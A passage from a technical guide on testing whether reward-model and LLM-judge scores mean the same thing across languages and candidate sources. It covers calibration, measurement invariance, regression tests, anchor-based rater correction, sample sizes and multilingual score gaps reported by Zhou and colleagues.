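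The theorem applies to reward models even though a reward of 2 isn't a probability. Smola and Smola replace calibration with sufficiency and show that, when base rates differ, only a perfect score can have both sufficiency and equal error rates. Their argument depends on f(s), the fraction correct at each score, so relabelling the scores doesn't change the result.

Chouldechova's version concerns a single threshold. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and predictive parity means that it is the same in every group. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, every group satisfies

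FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

By the equation, two groups with the same PPV (below 100%) but different base rates can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the threshold accepts nothing. In the example, PPV is 0.8 for both models, so the middle factor is 0.25. The first factor is 1 for the strong model and 0.25 for the weak one.

Chouldechova also notes that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated verifier gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. If five-sixths of the accepted mathematics answers score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6, 85% of them are correct. If only one-sixth of the accepted chat answers score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6, 65% of them are correct. A developer who finds different accuracy among the accepted answers in two groups therefore can't conclude from this alone that the scores are miscalibrated.

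Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, trace both results to Bayes' theorem. With fixed error rates, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct depends on how common correct candidates were in the pool. Doctors overlook this dependence when they read a positive test for a rare disease as if the disease were common.

### Shift, slope and noise

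Many answers are neither simply right nor simply wrong. For graded quality, psychologists often use a linear model, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend for checking whether a test measures the same thing in people and in language models. Applied to an evaluator, it is

score = a + b · quality + noise.

Groups can differ in the intercept a (a shift), the slope b or the spread of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, measurement invariance requires all three to be equal across groups. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 4 and an English answer's score equals its quality plus noise. The table shows average scores for Hindi answers under two kinds of mismatch.

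| Quality | English | Hindi with a shift (quality − 0.7) | Hindi with a flatter slope (1 + 0.5 · quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |

A score shift between languages acts as a prompt offset, changing the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. It therefore distorts global thresholds, pooled selection and comparisons of mean scores, but not the choice among answers to one prompt. A shift between candidate sources also distorts best-of-n selection when the candidates come from several models. Adjusting each group's scores by a single constant corrects such a shift, provided the developer can estimate the constant.

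In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) describes what looks like a shift between sources. Iyengar compared incorrect answers to mathematics problems from two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's incorrect answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's incorrect answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. This suggests that the larger model's scores are higher for correct and incorrect answers alike. However, counting reward models only tests whether the difference has a consistent direction across them, so individual reward models may still have unequal error rates after the adjustment.

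When the slopes differ, the size and even the direction of the mismatch depend on quality. With the flatter slope in the table, a threshold of 2 is fair, but a threshold of 2.5 passes English answers with quality above 2.5 and Hindi answers only with quality above 3. A threshold of 1.5 favours Hindi. Adding a constant to the Hindi scores would only move the point where the two scales agree. Comparing average scores could miss the problem completely, because if average quality were 2 in both languages, both averages would be 2. Comparisons of progress are also distorted, because a one-point improvement in quality raises the English average by 1 and the Hindi average by 0.5.

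Within a prompt, better answers still score higher on average when the slope is flatter. But if the noise stays the same, differences in quality produce score gaps that are smaller relative to the noise, so the evaluator ranks more pairs incorrectly. Comparing pairwise accuracy across languages can therefore reveal a difference in slope or noise, but not a shift.

Unequal noise leaves average scores correct at every level of quality, so means over many candidates remain comparable. It mainly damages decisions about individual candidates, especially at strict thresholds. Suppose answers in both languages have quality 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in English and 1 in Hindi. A threshold of 3 accepts 2% of the English answers and 16% of the Hindi ones, and a threshold of 1 rejects the same percentages. A filter that keeps only the very highest scores will tend to select answers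 from the noisier group whose scores were raised by noise.

Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once. Zhou and colleagues tested a correction that shifts each language's scores so that their average matches the overall average. They point out that such a shift can't equalise acceptance rates when the score distributions have different shapes. Slope and noise can both change the shape, but so can a wider range of quality in one language.

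### Equal measurement, unequal expectations

Now suppose that shift, slope and noise are all the same, so measurement invariance holds. Two answers with equal scores can still have different expected quality. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out by how much for psychological tests. With a = 0 and b = 1, the expected quality of a candidate that scores s is

(1 − ω) · m + ω · s,

where m is the average quality in the candidate's group and ω is the reliability of the score, meaning the squared correlation between score and quality within the group. The estimate lies between the score and the group average, because a high score is partly luck, and luck is a likelier explanation in a group where high quality is rare.

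If average quality is 3 in English and 2 in Hindi and ω is 0.8, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3.8 in English and 3.6 in Hindi. The difference is much larger with a weak evaluator. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 for GPT-5's ratings, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.22. If that reliability applied within each language, the expected qualities would be 3.2 in English and 2.4 in Hindi.

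Sočan's formula also implies that if both groups have the same average quality, a score far above average is stronger evidence of quality in the group with more reliable scores. Using one threshold for both groups then undervalues that group's high-scoring answers.

Dividing graded quality into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" causes a further complication. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that measurement invariance on the underlying scale doesn't generally produce equal error rates after such a division. In their numerical example, a candidate is acceptable if its quality is above 0 and passes if its score is above 0. The score is the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A candidate of quality 1 then fails 16% of the time and one of quality 2 fails 2% of the time, whatever its group. In the first group, 80%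 of the candidates have quality 1 and 20% have quality 2, and in the second group the shares are reversed. The test rejects 13% of the first group's acceptable candidates and 5% of the second's, because more of the first group's candidates are close to the cutoff.

Heesen and Romeijn corrected some errors in the original proofs and showed that the result doesn't depend on normal distributions or on a linear score. Unequal error rates on pass/fail labels are therefore not enough to show bias. A reward model could reject a larger share of acceptable answers in Hindi than in English because it marks Hindi down, or because more of the acceptable Hindi answers are only barely acceptable. To tell which, a developer needs to compare answers of the same quality, measured on a finer scale than pass or fail.

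### What mean scores and calibration can hide

A gap between the mean scores of two groups is easy to measure and to misread. In the linear model with equal slopes, it has two parts:

gap in mean scores = (difference in shift) + b · (difference in average quality).

Suppose English answers average 1.5 and Hindi answers 0.5, and b is 1. The Hindi answers may be one point worse with no shift, equally good with a shift of one point against them, or one point better with a shift of two points against them. Equal averages wouldn't rule out a shift either. A gap in means is evidence about the evaluator only if the developer knows that average quality is equal or how much it differs.

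When base rates differ, a calibrated verifier must give the two models different mean scores. The means in the earlier example are 0.5 and 0.2 because those are the shares of correct answers. Acceptance rates can also differ when error rates are equal. The verifier that accepts 90% of correct and 10% of incorrect answers from both models accepts 50% of one model's answers and 26% of the other's. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a score can have equal error rates and equal acceptance rates at every threshold only if it carries no information about which candidates are correct.

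A score can be calibrated within each group without helping to identify correct answers. Suppose a verifier gives every answer the base rate of the model that produced it, 0.5 for the strong model and 0.2 for the weak one. It is perfectly calibrated for both, but a threshold of 0.4 would keep all 700 answers from the strong model, including 350 incorrect ones, and discard all 140 correct answers from the weak model. A calibration test therefore needs an accompanying measure of how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers within each group.

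A verifier can also be calibrated on a group as a whole even when it is miscalibrated on parts of it, because the errors cancel out. For example, it might be overconfident on Hindi mathematics and underconfident on Hindi chat, but calibrated on Hindi overall. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures multicalibration, which is calibration in many overlapping groups at once.

### Choosing a criterion for the decision

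A developer who filters answers to get as many correct ones as possible needs the condition from score to quality. Suppose keeping a correct answer is worth 1 and keeping an incorrect one costs c. An answer with a calibrated score s is worth keeping if

s − c(1 − s) > 0, or s > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, the cut-off is 0.5. The group doesn't appear in the formula, so the same threshold is best for every group, even though it accepts 91% of the strong model's correct answers and 57% of the weak model's. Sufficiency is enough for this if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct, because the developer can then find the reward score at which f(s) reaches the cut-off.

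Treating languages or sources equally requires the condition from quality to score. For example, if a safety gate blocks more of the acceptable replies in Hindi than in another language, Hindi speakers have a reasonable complaint, even if a score of 0.8 means the same in both languages. Borsboom and colleagues define an unbiased test by measurement invariance for a similar reason, since the alternative definition would count a test as unbiased even if equally able people from different groups had different expected scores.

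When the verifier is weak, treating the two models equally can mean accepting many incorrect answers or rejecting many correct ones. To accept 91% of the weak model's correct answers in the example, a developer would have to accept 480 of its 600 answers that score 0.1. That would add 48 correct answers and 432 incorrect ones, and only 22% of the weak model's accepted answers would be correct. The developer could instead reject some of the strong model's answers that score 0.8, but four in five of those are correct. Either way, the thresholds equalise only one of the two error rates. A more accurate verifier would let the developer accept more correct answers and bring the two models' error rates closer together.

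For benchmark averages, the most useful property is usually that equal quality gets equal scores on average. With graded scores, equal shift and slope are enough, since noise averages out. With pass/fail verdicts, equal error rates are enough to rank models correctly, provided that the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The formula in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which deals with LLM judges that accept too many invalid answers, is

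pass rate = accuracy · (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) · FPR.

With error rates of 10%, true accuracies of 50% and 20% become pass rates of 50% and 26%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. A developer who knows the error rates can calculate the true accuracy from the pass rate.

Averaging calibrated scores would give the true accuracies. But to confirm that the scores are calibrated for a new model, a developer needs correctness labels for a sample of that model's answers, and those labels would already give an estimate of its accuracy. Earlier calibration may not carry over to the new model, even under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. The benchmark must also average the scores rather than count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.5. In the first example, the average scores equal the true accuracies of 50% and 20%, but the shares of scores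 above 0.5 are 57% and 14%, which widens the gap from 30 percentage points to 43.

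## How to build a test of comparability

A test of whether scores are comparable has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the scores will drive, such as a filter with a threshold of 2, and the criterion it needs.
2. Name the groups that the decision will mix.
3. Obtain candidates whose quality is known or matched across the groups. These form the audit set.
4. Score them with the same evaluator, prompt template and settings as in the real pipeline.
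5. Estimate the gaps between groups, with an interval around each.
6. Decide whether the gaps matter, using a limit chosen before scoring.

The decision affects which candidates to collect. Suppose every answer in the audit set scores below 0 or above 4. A threshold of 2 then accepts the same answers with or without a Hindi shift of 0.7, so the test would miss a shift that matters a lot for answers scoring between 1 and 3. Where possible, the groups should also differ in only one respect. For example, the same models could answer questions on the same subjects in Hindi and English.

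The third step is the hardest, but comparing raw averages cannot replace it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal" (2026)* audits a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. On average, 48 closed models passed 78% of the items and 33 open-weight models passed 51%. Because that gap may reflect a real difference in ability, the audit first matches models on estimated ability, then checks whether the chance of passing an item still depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight.

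### Four ways to fix quality

**Parallel translations** let the developer score the same prompt and response in every language, as Zhou and colleagues did with professional translations in 23 languages. The content is identical, so it can't explain a gap in scores, but the quality of the writing still can. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation (2026)* tried to match content by generating dialogues in a controlled way in several languages. Estonian annotators found the dialogues coherent but too formal, with expressions that felt translated from English. An evaluator could reasonably give such text a lower score. Translation also only helps with comparisons across languages, because an algebra solution can't be translated into a chat reply.

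**Answers can be checked against ground truth.** A program can compare a mathematics answer with the known result or run code against tests. This works across languages, subjects and candidate sources, but only for tasks with checkable answers. It also treats all correct answers as equal, even those with flawed reasoning. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment (2026)* uses known correct and incorrect answers to mark the two ends of a quality scale, and first checks that the judges can tell them apart, because the ends of the scale are meaningless if they can't.

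A developer can build a test by injecting a known amount of error into good answers. This takes little work and gives several levels of quality instead of two. However, the injected errors may not resemble real mistakes, and the same error can do different amounts of harm in different subjects. One wrong step can ruin a proof, while one wrong detail in advice on storing mangoes may hardly matter. The method therefore suits comparisons between languages better than comparisons between subjects.

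**Human ratings** can cover real answers to open-ended questions, which the other methods mostly can't handle, but the raters may not share a scale either.

Agreement among LLM judges can't serve as a fifth method, because judges with similar training data can agree for the same wrong reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) makes this point and reports that, on five benchmarks, the majority vote of a panel of judges was wrong for 19% to 37% of items. Statistical models of judges have a similar limit. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a response from how a judge uses its rating scale, by having the judge rate each response under several variants of one prompt. But it infers quality from the judge's own ratings, so if the judge marks Hindi responses down under every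 variant, the statistical model will estimate lower quality for them.

### When human raters use different standards

Few people can rate answers in both Hindi and Bulgarian, so a multilingual audit set usually needs different raters for each language. *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, a study of essay scoring, draws on a long-standing finding from educational research that raters who correlate equally well with a criterion can still differ in severity.

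Shared anchor items can reveal differences in how leniently raters score. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, wanted to know whether a translation system was good enough to use in each of 14 languages. Professional translators rated its output from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved meaning. They all also rated the same 1,000 anchor pairs, each a machine translation into English and an English reference. Because the anchors are the same for everyone, raters who give them a higher average are more lenient. If the agreed average is 3.0 and a language's raters give 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all the scores for that language.

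For translation into English, Hindi had the highest raw average, 4.94, and Bulgarian had 3.70. The anchors showed that the Hindi raters were 0.30 points too lenient and the Bulgarian raters 0.49 points too strict. The corrected averages were 4.64 for Hindi and 4.19 for Bulgarian, so differences in rater strictness accounted for almost two-thirds of the original gap.

No true scores existed to confirm the correction, but it raised the correlation with an automatic translation metric from 0.80 to 0.85, which is encouraging but modest evidence. The method also assumes that people are as strict when comparing two English sentences as when comparing a Hindi sentence with its translation. Because it only shifts scores, it can't correct for raters who use a wider or narrower part of the scale. Licht and colleagues tried to fit a slope as well, using human reference translations as a second anchor.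 That requires the references to be equally good in every language, and the correlation with the metric was slightly lower (0.84).

Later translation projects kept the anchors. *No Language Left Behind (2022)* used them to adjust scores across languages. *SeamlessM4T (2023)*, which introduced a model that translates speech and text, mixed them in with the ordinary items. It notes that this can identify teams of raters whose standards are too far off, so that they can be given more training or their results can be excluded. Experts in different subjects are harder to anchor. A mathematician and a doctor can both rate a general chat reply, but they may not be as strict there as they are in their own fields.

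Average scores on anchors also don't show how noisy the raters are. In *MEDAL (2025)*, which tests LLMs as judges of multilingual dialogue, two annotators gave overall ratings within one point of each other for 84% of the English dialogues but only 68% of the Chinese ones. Noisier labels would make an evaluator look less accurate in Chinese even if it worked equally well in both languages.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put human and LLM raters on one scale with a Rasch model, a standard tool of educational measurement. They used a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. For each question, the model predicts how likely a rater is to choose a rating k rather than the one below it:

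log-odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for k.

The human ratings fixed the first two terms, and the researchers then estimated the severity of nine LLMs. All nine were less severe than the median person, which here means that they called comments hateful more readily. The researchers then added a term for every combination of an LLM and a group that the comments targeted. Of these 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. For example, all nine LLMs called a comment hateful more readily if it targeted Muslims. A comparability test is meant to detect this kind of mismatch, but the terms measure departures from the human scale. If the human raters themselves treated some groups differently, the difference would appear in these terms as if it came from the LLMs.

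### XQ-MEval, a test with injected errors

*XQ-MEval (2026)* is a detailed example of the injected-error design. It tests translation metrics, which score machine translations. Many of these metrics are trained models, so they raise the same problem as reward models. Developers often average a metric's scores over many languages, which assumes that equally good translations get equal scores whatever the language.

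The researchers began with 102 English sentences and their professional translations into nine languages: Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o then produced up to eight damaged versions of each translation, each with one major error. It added or omitted information, changed the meaning, or left a phrase in English, and it could make each of these four kinds of error in either half of the sentence.

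Native speakers then checked that each marked error changed the meaning and that the rest of the sentence was intact. Six languages had two reviewers each, who agreed on 96% to 98% of cases, and the researchers kept only the errors that both approved. Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one reviewer each. The researchers then combined errors that didn't overlap to make translations with zero to five major errors. MQM, a standard scheme for human evaluation of translations, subtracts 5 points for each major error, so translations with the same number of errors have the same score in every language.

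The metrics did not treat them equally. The table shows average scores from COMET and xCOMET, two trained metrics for which higher is better.

| Language | COMET, 1 error | COMET, 5 errors | xCOMET, 1 error | xCOMET, 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 |
| French | 86.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 | 30.0 |
| Japanese | 92.6 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 31.9 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 |
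| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 |

COMET gave Japanese translations with two errors a higher average score (88.9) than French translations with one. xCOMET gave German translations with four errors a higher average score (66.1) than Lao translations with one. Which languages scored higher also depended on the metric. Among translations with five errors, Sinhala had the highest COMET average of the nine languages and the lowest xCOMET average.

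COMET's scores for German and Sinhala show both a shift and a difference in slope. With one error, Sinhala scores 5 points above German. Between one error and five, German loses 23 points and Sinhala loses 13, so the gap grows to 15 points.

The researchers measure the mismatch with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the nine language averages divided by their mean. As the number of errors increased from one to five, the coefficient rose from 2.5% to 7.6% for COMET and from 10% to 29% for xCOMET. The xCOMET figure exaggerates the change, because the mean fell from about 80 to 34 while the standard deviation rose only from about 8 to 10. For COMET, the standard deviation itself more than doubled.

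To correct the scores, the researchers subtract each language's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated over equal numbers of translations at each of the six quality levels. Every language then has the same mix of quality, which an ordinary pool doesn't guarantee, so differences in the mean and spread come from the metric. The correction raised the rank correlation between COMET's scores and the known quality from 0.89 to 0.93 for simulated translation systems covering all nine languages, and from 0.42 to 0.48 for single translations.

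Those gains were measured on the same collection of sentences used to compute the means and standard deviations. The researchers also tried the correction on real translations into German and Spanish, where one metric's correlation with the human ranking of systems rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. But real translations into German and Russian with similar human scores also got different metric scores, so artificial errors aren't the only cause of the mismatch.

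The main uncertainty is whether equal numbers of errors mean equal quality. A phrase left in English may bother a German reader less than a Lao reader, who has to switch to another script. The four kinds of error make up about 46% of the errors in existing MQM data. They leave out fluency problems, which are harder to equate across languages.

### Calibration curves and the regression test

Once the audit set is scored and labelled, the simplest analysis is to plot a calibration curve for each group. The developer divides the scores into the same ranges for every group and plots the share of correct candidates in each range. If the curves coincide, a given score is equally strong evidence of correctness in every group. The curves need a lot of data, though. If 70 of the 100 Hindi answers in a range are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share correct still runs from about 61% to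 79%.

A logistic regression uses all the data at once. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, s its score, and G a variable that is 0 for English and 1 for Hindi:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·s + β₂·G + β₃·s·G.

Psychologists use a regression of this form to test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a test question correctly. *Are There Gender Differences in Emotion Comprehension?* applies the test to girls and boys and credits it to Swaminathan and Rogers. The analyst fits three models: one with only the score, one that adds the group term β₂, and one that also adds the interaction β₃. *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* gives the usual check for whether an added term improves the fit, which is to compare the drop in −2 times the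 log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A drop above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In the psychological test, the score stands for ability and the outcome is the answer to one question. Here the score comes from the evaluator and the outcome is whether the candidate is correct. This is closer to Anne Cleary's definition of test bias, described in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness (2018)*. She called a test biased if predictions based on its scores were consistently too high or too low for one group.

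Suppose β₀ is −3, β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 1.05 and β₃ is 0. English answers then have a 50% chance of being correct at a score of 2, and Hindi answers at a score of 1.3. A Hindi answer is as likely to be correct as an English answer that scores β₂/β₁ = 0.7 higher.

Now let β₃ be −0.5, so that the Hindi curve is flatter.

| Score | English answers correct | Hindi answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 28% |
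| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 3 | 82% | 74% |

The Hindi scores are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. In a model without the interaction, these errors could average out to almost no gap, so a small group term isn't reassuring until the interaction has been tested. With the interaction, β₂ is the gap at a score of zero. Subtracting the threshold from every score before fitting makes β₂ the gap at the threshold, which is usually the gap that matters.

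There is a trap in reading β₂ as a shift in the evaluator's scale. Suppose measurement invariance holds, but 50% of the English answers and 20% of the Hindi answers are correct. By Bayes' theorem, β₂ then equals the difference in the log-odds of the two base rates:

ln(0.2 / 0.8) − ln(0.5 / 0.5) ≈ −1.39.

The regression shows a large group effect even though the evaluator scores both groups the same way. To test for a shift, the developer should use the same share of correct answers in each group. To test whether scores are calibrated for a real pool, the developer should use an audit set with the same mix as the pool. When quality is graded, the developer can avoid the problem by regressing the score on quality, group and their interaction, which directly estimates the shift and the difference in slope.

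### Acceptance rates and intervals

The developer should also apply the planned threshold to the audit set and compare acceptance rates between groups. If the groups are matched on quality, a gap shows how much the evaluator's scale changes the decision. If the candidates have correctness labels, it is better to calculate the rates separately for correct and incorrect ones. Repeating the comparison at slightly higher and lower thresholds will show whether the gap changes direction.

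Each gap needs a confidence interval, but the usual formulas assume that candidates are independent. Responses to the same prompt, or to translations of it, are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's overall accuracy. Allowing for the repeated problems nearly doubled it, to 1.62.

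The bootstrap is a simple remedy. The developer randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt in every language, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the threshold is a percentile of the pool, the developer should recalculate it in each repetition too. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups of related items in this way.

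Using the same prompts in both languages makes the overall average score less certain. It can also make the estimated gap between the languages more precise, because a hard problem lowers the scores in both and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Resampling by prompt accounts for both effects.

### How many candidates the test needs

Suppose the evaluator accepts 50% of candidates in one group and 55% in another, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With independent candidates, the number needed in each group is

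n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Each product p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so a safe figure is

n = 7.85 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 per group.

The number of candidates needed per group is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 390 candidates per group. With only 100 per group, the gap would have to be about 20 points to be detected.

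Pairing reduces the number needed. Suppose the developer scores each answer in both languages and the evaluator accepts 15% of the answers only in Hindi and 10% only in English. The other 75% get the same verdict in both languages, so they add nothing to the gap. The variance of the difference is 0.25 − 0.05² ≈ 0.25, half as large as without pairing, and about 780 pairs are enough. Miller generalizes this calculation and shows that the reduction grows with the correlation between the two sets of scores.

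Taking several responses to each prompt increases the variance if the groups have different prompts. With four responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the variance is 1 + 3 · 0.5 = 2.5 times as large. The developer would then need about 3,900 responses per group, from about 980 prompts. Adding a response to a new prompt therefore improves the estimate more than adding another response to an existing one.

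### Whether a gap matters

With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Psychologists therefore also measure how much the group terms improve the regression's predictions, but they don't agree on a cut-off. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* describes two sets of rules based on the increase in R², a measure of fit. Under one set, an effect is moderate if the increase is at least 0.13, and under the other, at least 0.035. The two sets can flag very different numbers of items.

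A developer can instead choose a limit relevant to the decision, such as a difference of 5 percentage points in acceptance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)*, which tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, fixes such limits in advance. If the interval for the gap runs from 1 to 4 points, the gap is real but within the limit. If it runs from 7 to 12, the scores need correcting. If it runs from −3 to 12, the result is inconclusive, and reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading.

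Showing that a gap is small takes more data than detecting one. Even if the true gap is zero, the developer needs about 2,100 independent candidates per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls within 5 points of zero.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Ten languages make 45 pairs, and about two would appear significant at the 5% level even if no gaps existed. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. Chandrahas applied this method to a published comparison of nine language models on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs.

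Finally, the developer can test the procedure itself on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. With a reward model, the developer can split the English prompts at random into two groups, which should show no gap beyond chance. The developer can then subtract 0.7 from every score in one group and run the analysis again. If the analysis doesn't recover a shift of about 0.7, the audit set is too small or the analysis has a mistake, and finding no gap between English and Hindi would be weak evidence that none exists.

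## Testing scores across languages

Zhou and colleagues scored the same responses in 23 languages, and the Hindi, Hebrew and Greek versions generally got higher scores than the English, French or Italian ones. A developer might expect an evaluator to score Hindi answers too low, because most language models have learned from far more English than Hindi.

### The same responses in 23 languages

The responses came from RewardBench and *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a translation of RewardBench into other languages. For each language, Zhou and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of the four core sections (ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning) and scored only the rejected response to each. They left out the chosen responses because those tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which would hide differences between languages.

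Four LLM judges rated the responses from 1 to 5, following instructions in the same language as the response. Their average rating ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English at 3.25. Four reward models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same prompts and responses without instructions. After these models' scores were rescaled to be roughly comparable, Greek had the highest average and English the lowest. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators.

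Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web, which Zhou and colleagues measured by each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The rank correlation between this share and the average reward score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that one order is the exact reverse of the other. The relationship was weaker for the judges. There were exceptions, such as Indonesian, which the reward models scored almost as low as English. M-RewardBench classes none of the tested languages as low-resource, and it classes Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource, so the results may not extend to a language like Lao.

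The evaluators mostly agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest, but not on the details. On reasoning, a Skywork reward model based on Gemma gave English the highest average of all 23 languages. M-Prometheus, the only evaluator trained specifically for multilingual judging, ranked English fourth from the top overall and Arabic fourth from the bottom. Its averages also varied more between languages than those of the other three judges. The language averages of two reward models based on the same Llama model had a correlation of 0.59, while the correlation for some other pairs of evaluators was near zero. A developer therefore can't assume that language differences measured for one evaluator will be the same for another.

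Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on safety and harder chat with two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Both again gave higher ratings to lower-resource languages, with rank correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. The highest and lowest language averages differed by about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7 to 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B. The translated instructions may explain some of the judges' differences between languages, but they can't explain the reward models' differences.

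### Large acceptance gaps, high pairwise accuracy

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the differences would matter to a filter by setting a global threshold at the median score for each evaluator and section. They compared the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates. For the reward models, the gap was 20 percentage points on reasoning, 34 on chat, 37 on safety and 43 on harder chat. These figures appear to be averages over the four models, since one model had a larger gap between just two languages.

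That model, a Skywork reward model based on Llama, accepted 23% of the English safety responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. All the scored responses were the worse of their pair, so a higher acceptance rate means that more bad answers pass. The model's pairwise accuracy on safety, the usual test, was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, which would have given little indication of the problem. For the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the better response challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. The model ranks the two correctly in both languages, but the worse response scores −4.51 in English, where the filter removes it, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passes.

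Many, but not all, of the results in Zhou and colleagues' paper match its description of pairwise accuracy as above 90% and stable across languages. On chat and safety, the four reward models averaged between 83% and 91%. URM, a Llama-based reward model, fell from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew chat. The paper doesn't report accuracy by language for harder chat, where the acceptance gap was largest. Its main point doesn't depend on these cases, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%.

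Such differences can affect deployed systems. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit that found Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, led to the moderation of roughly four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

### Does uncertainty raise the scores?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain what good text looks like. To measure uncertainty, they used the base language model underlying each reward model. It assigns a probability to every token in a response, and the negative logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the token is. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. The sum over the response is its negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

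NLL = −Σ ln P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Researchers often divide this sum by the number of tokens, so that long texts don't count as more surprising just because they are long. Zhou and colleagues did not, because tokenizers split text in less familiar languages into more tokens, and dividing by the larger number would cancel much of the difference they wanted to measure. For URM's base model, the average NLL was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the averages per token were almost equal, at 34.0 and 33.5.

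If the average NLL per token is nearly constant, as these figures suggest, summed NLL differs between languages mainly because token counts do. A correlation between NLL and score could then mean that the reward models favour responses with more tokens, regardless of uncertainty. The averages per token are also implausibly high, so there may be an error in the calculation. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average 11.8, and ordinary English should average much less.

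Languages with a higher NLL got higher scores when the scores were averaged over all the reward models and sections, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The relationship was less consistent within the 16 combinations of reward model and section, where the correlation averaged 0.38. It was significantly positive in nine combinations, significantly negative in one and unclear in six.

Measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities also support the link. URM rates five attributes of every response, and its scores were higher in languages where the five ratings differed more (a correlation of 0.73). For two of the judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgments of each response and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Ratings were higher in languages where the judgments differed more, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

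The next question was whether uncertainty accounts for the whole language effect. For each of the 16 combinations, Zhou and colleagues fitted three regressions:

1. score = β₀ + β₁ · NLL
2. score = β₀ + a separate constant for each language
3. score = β₀ + β₁ · NLL + a separate constant for each language

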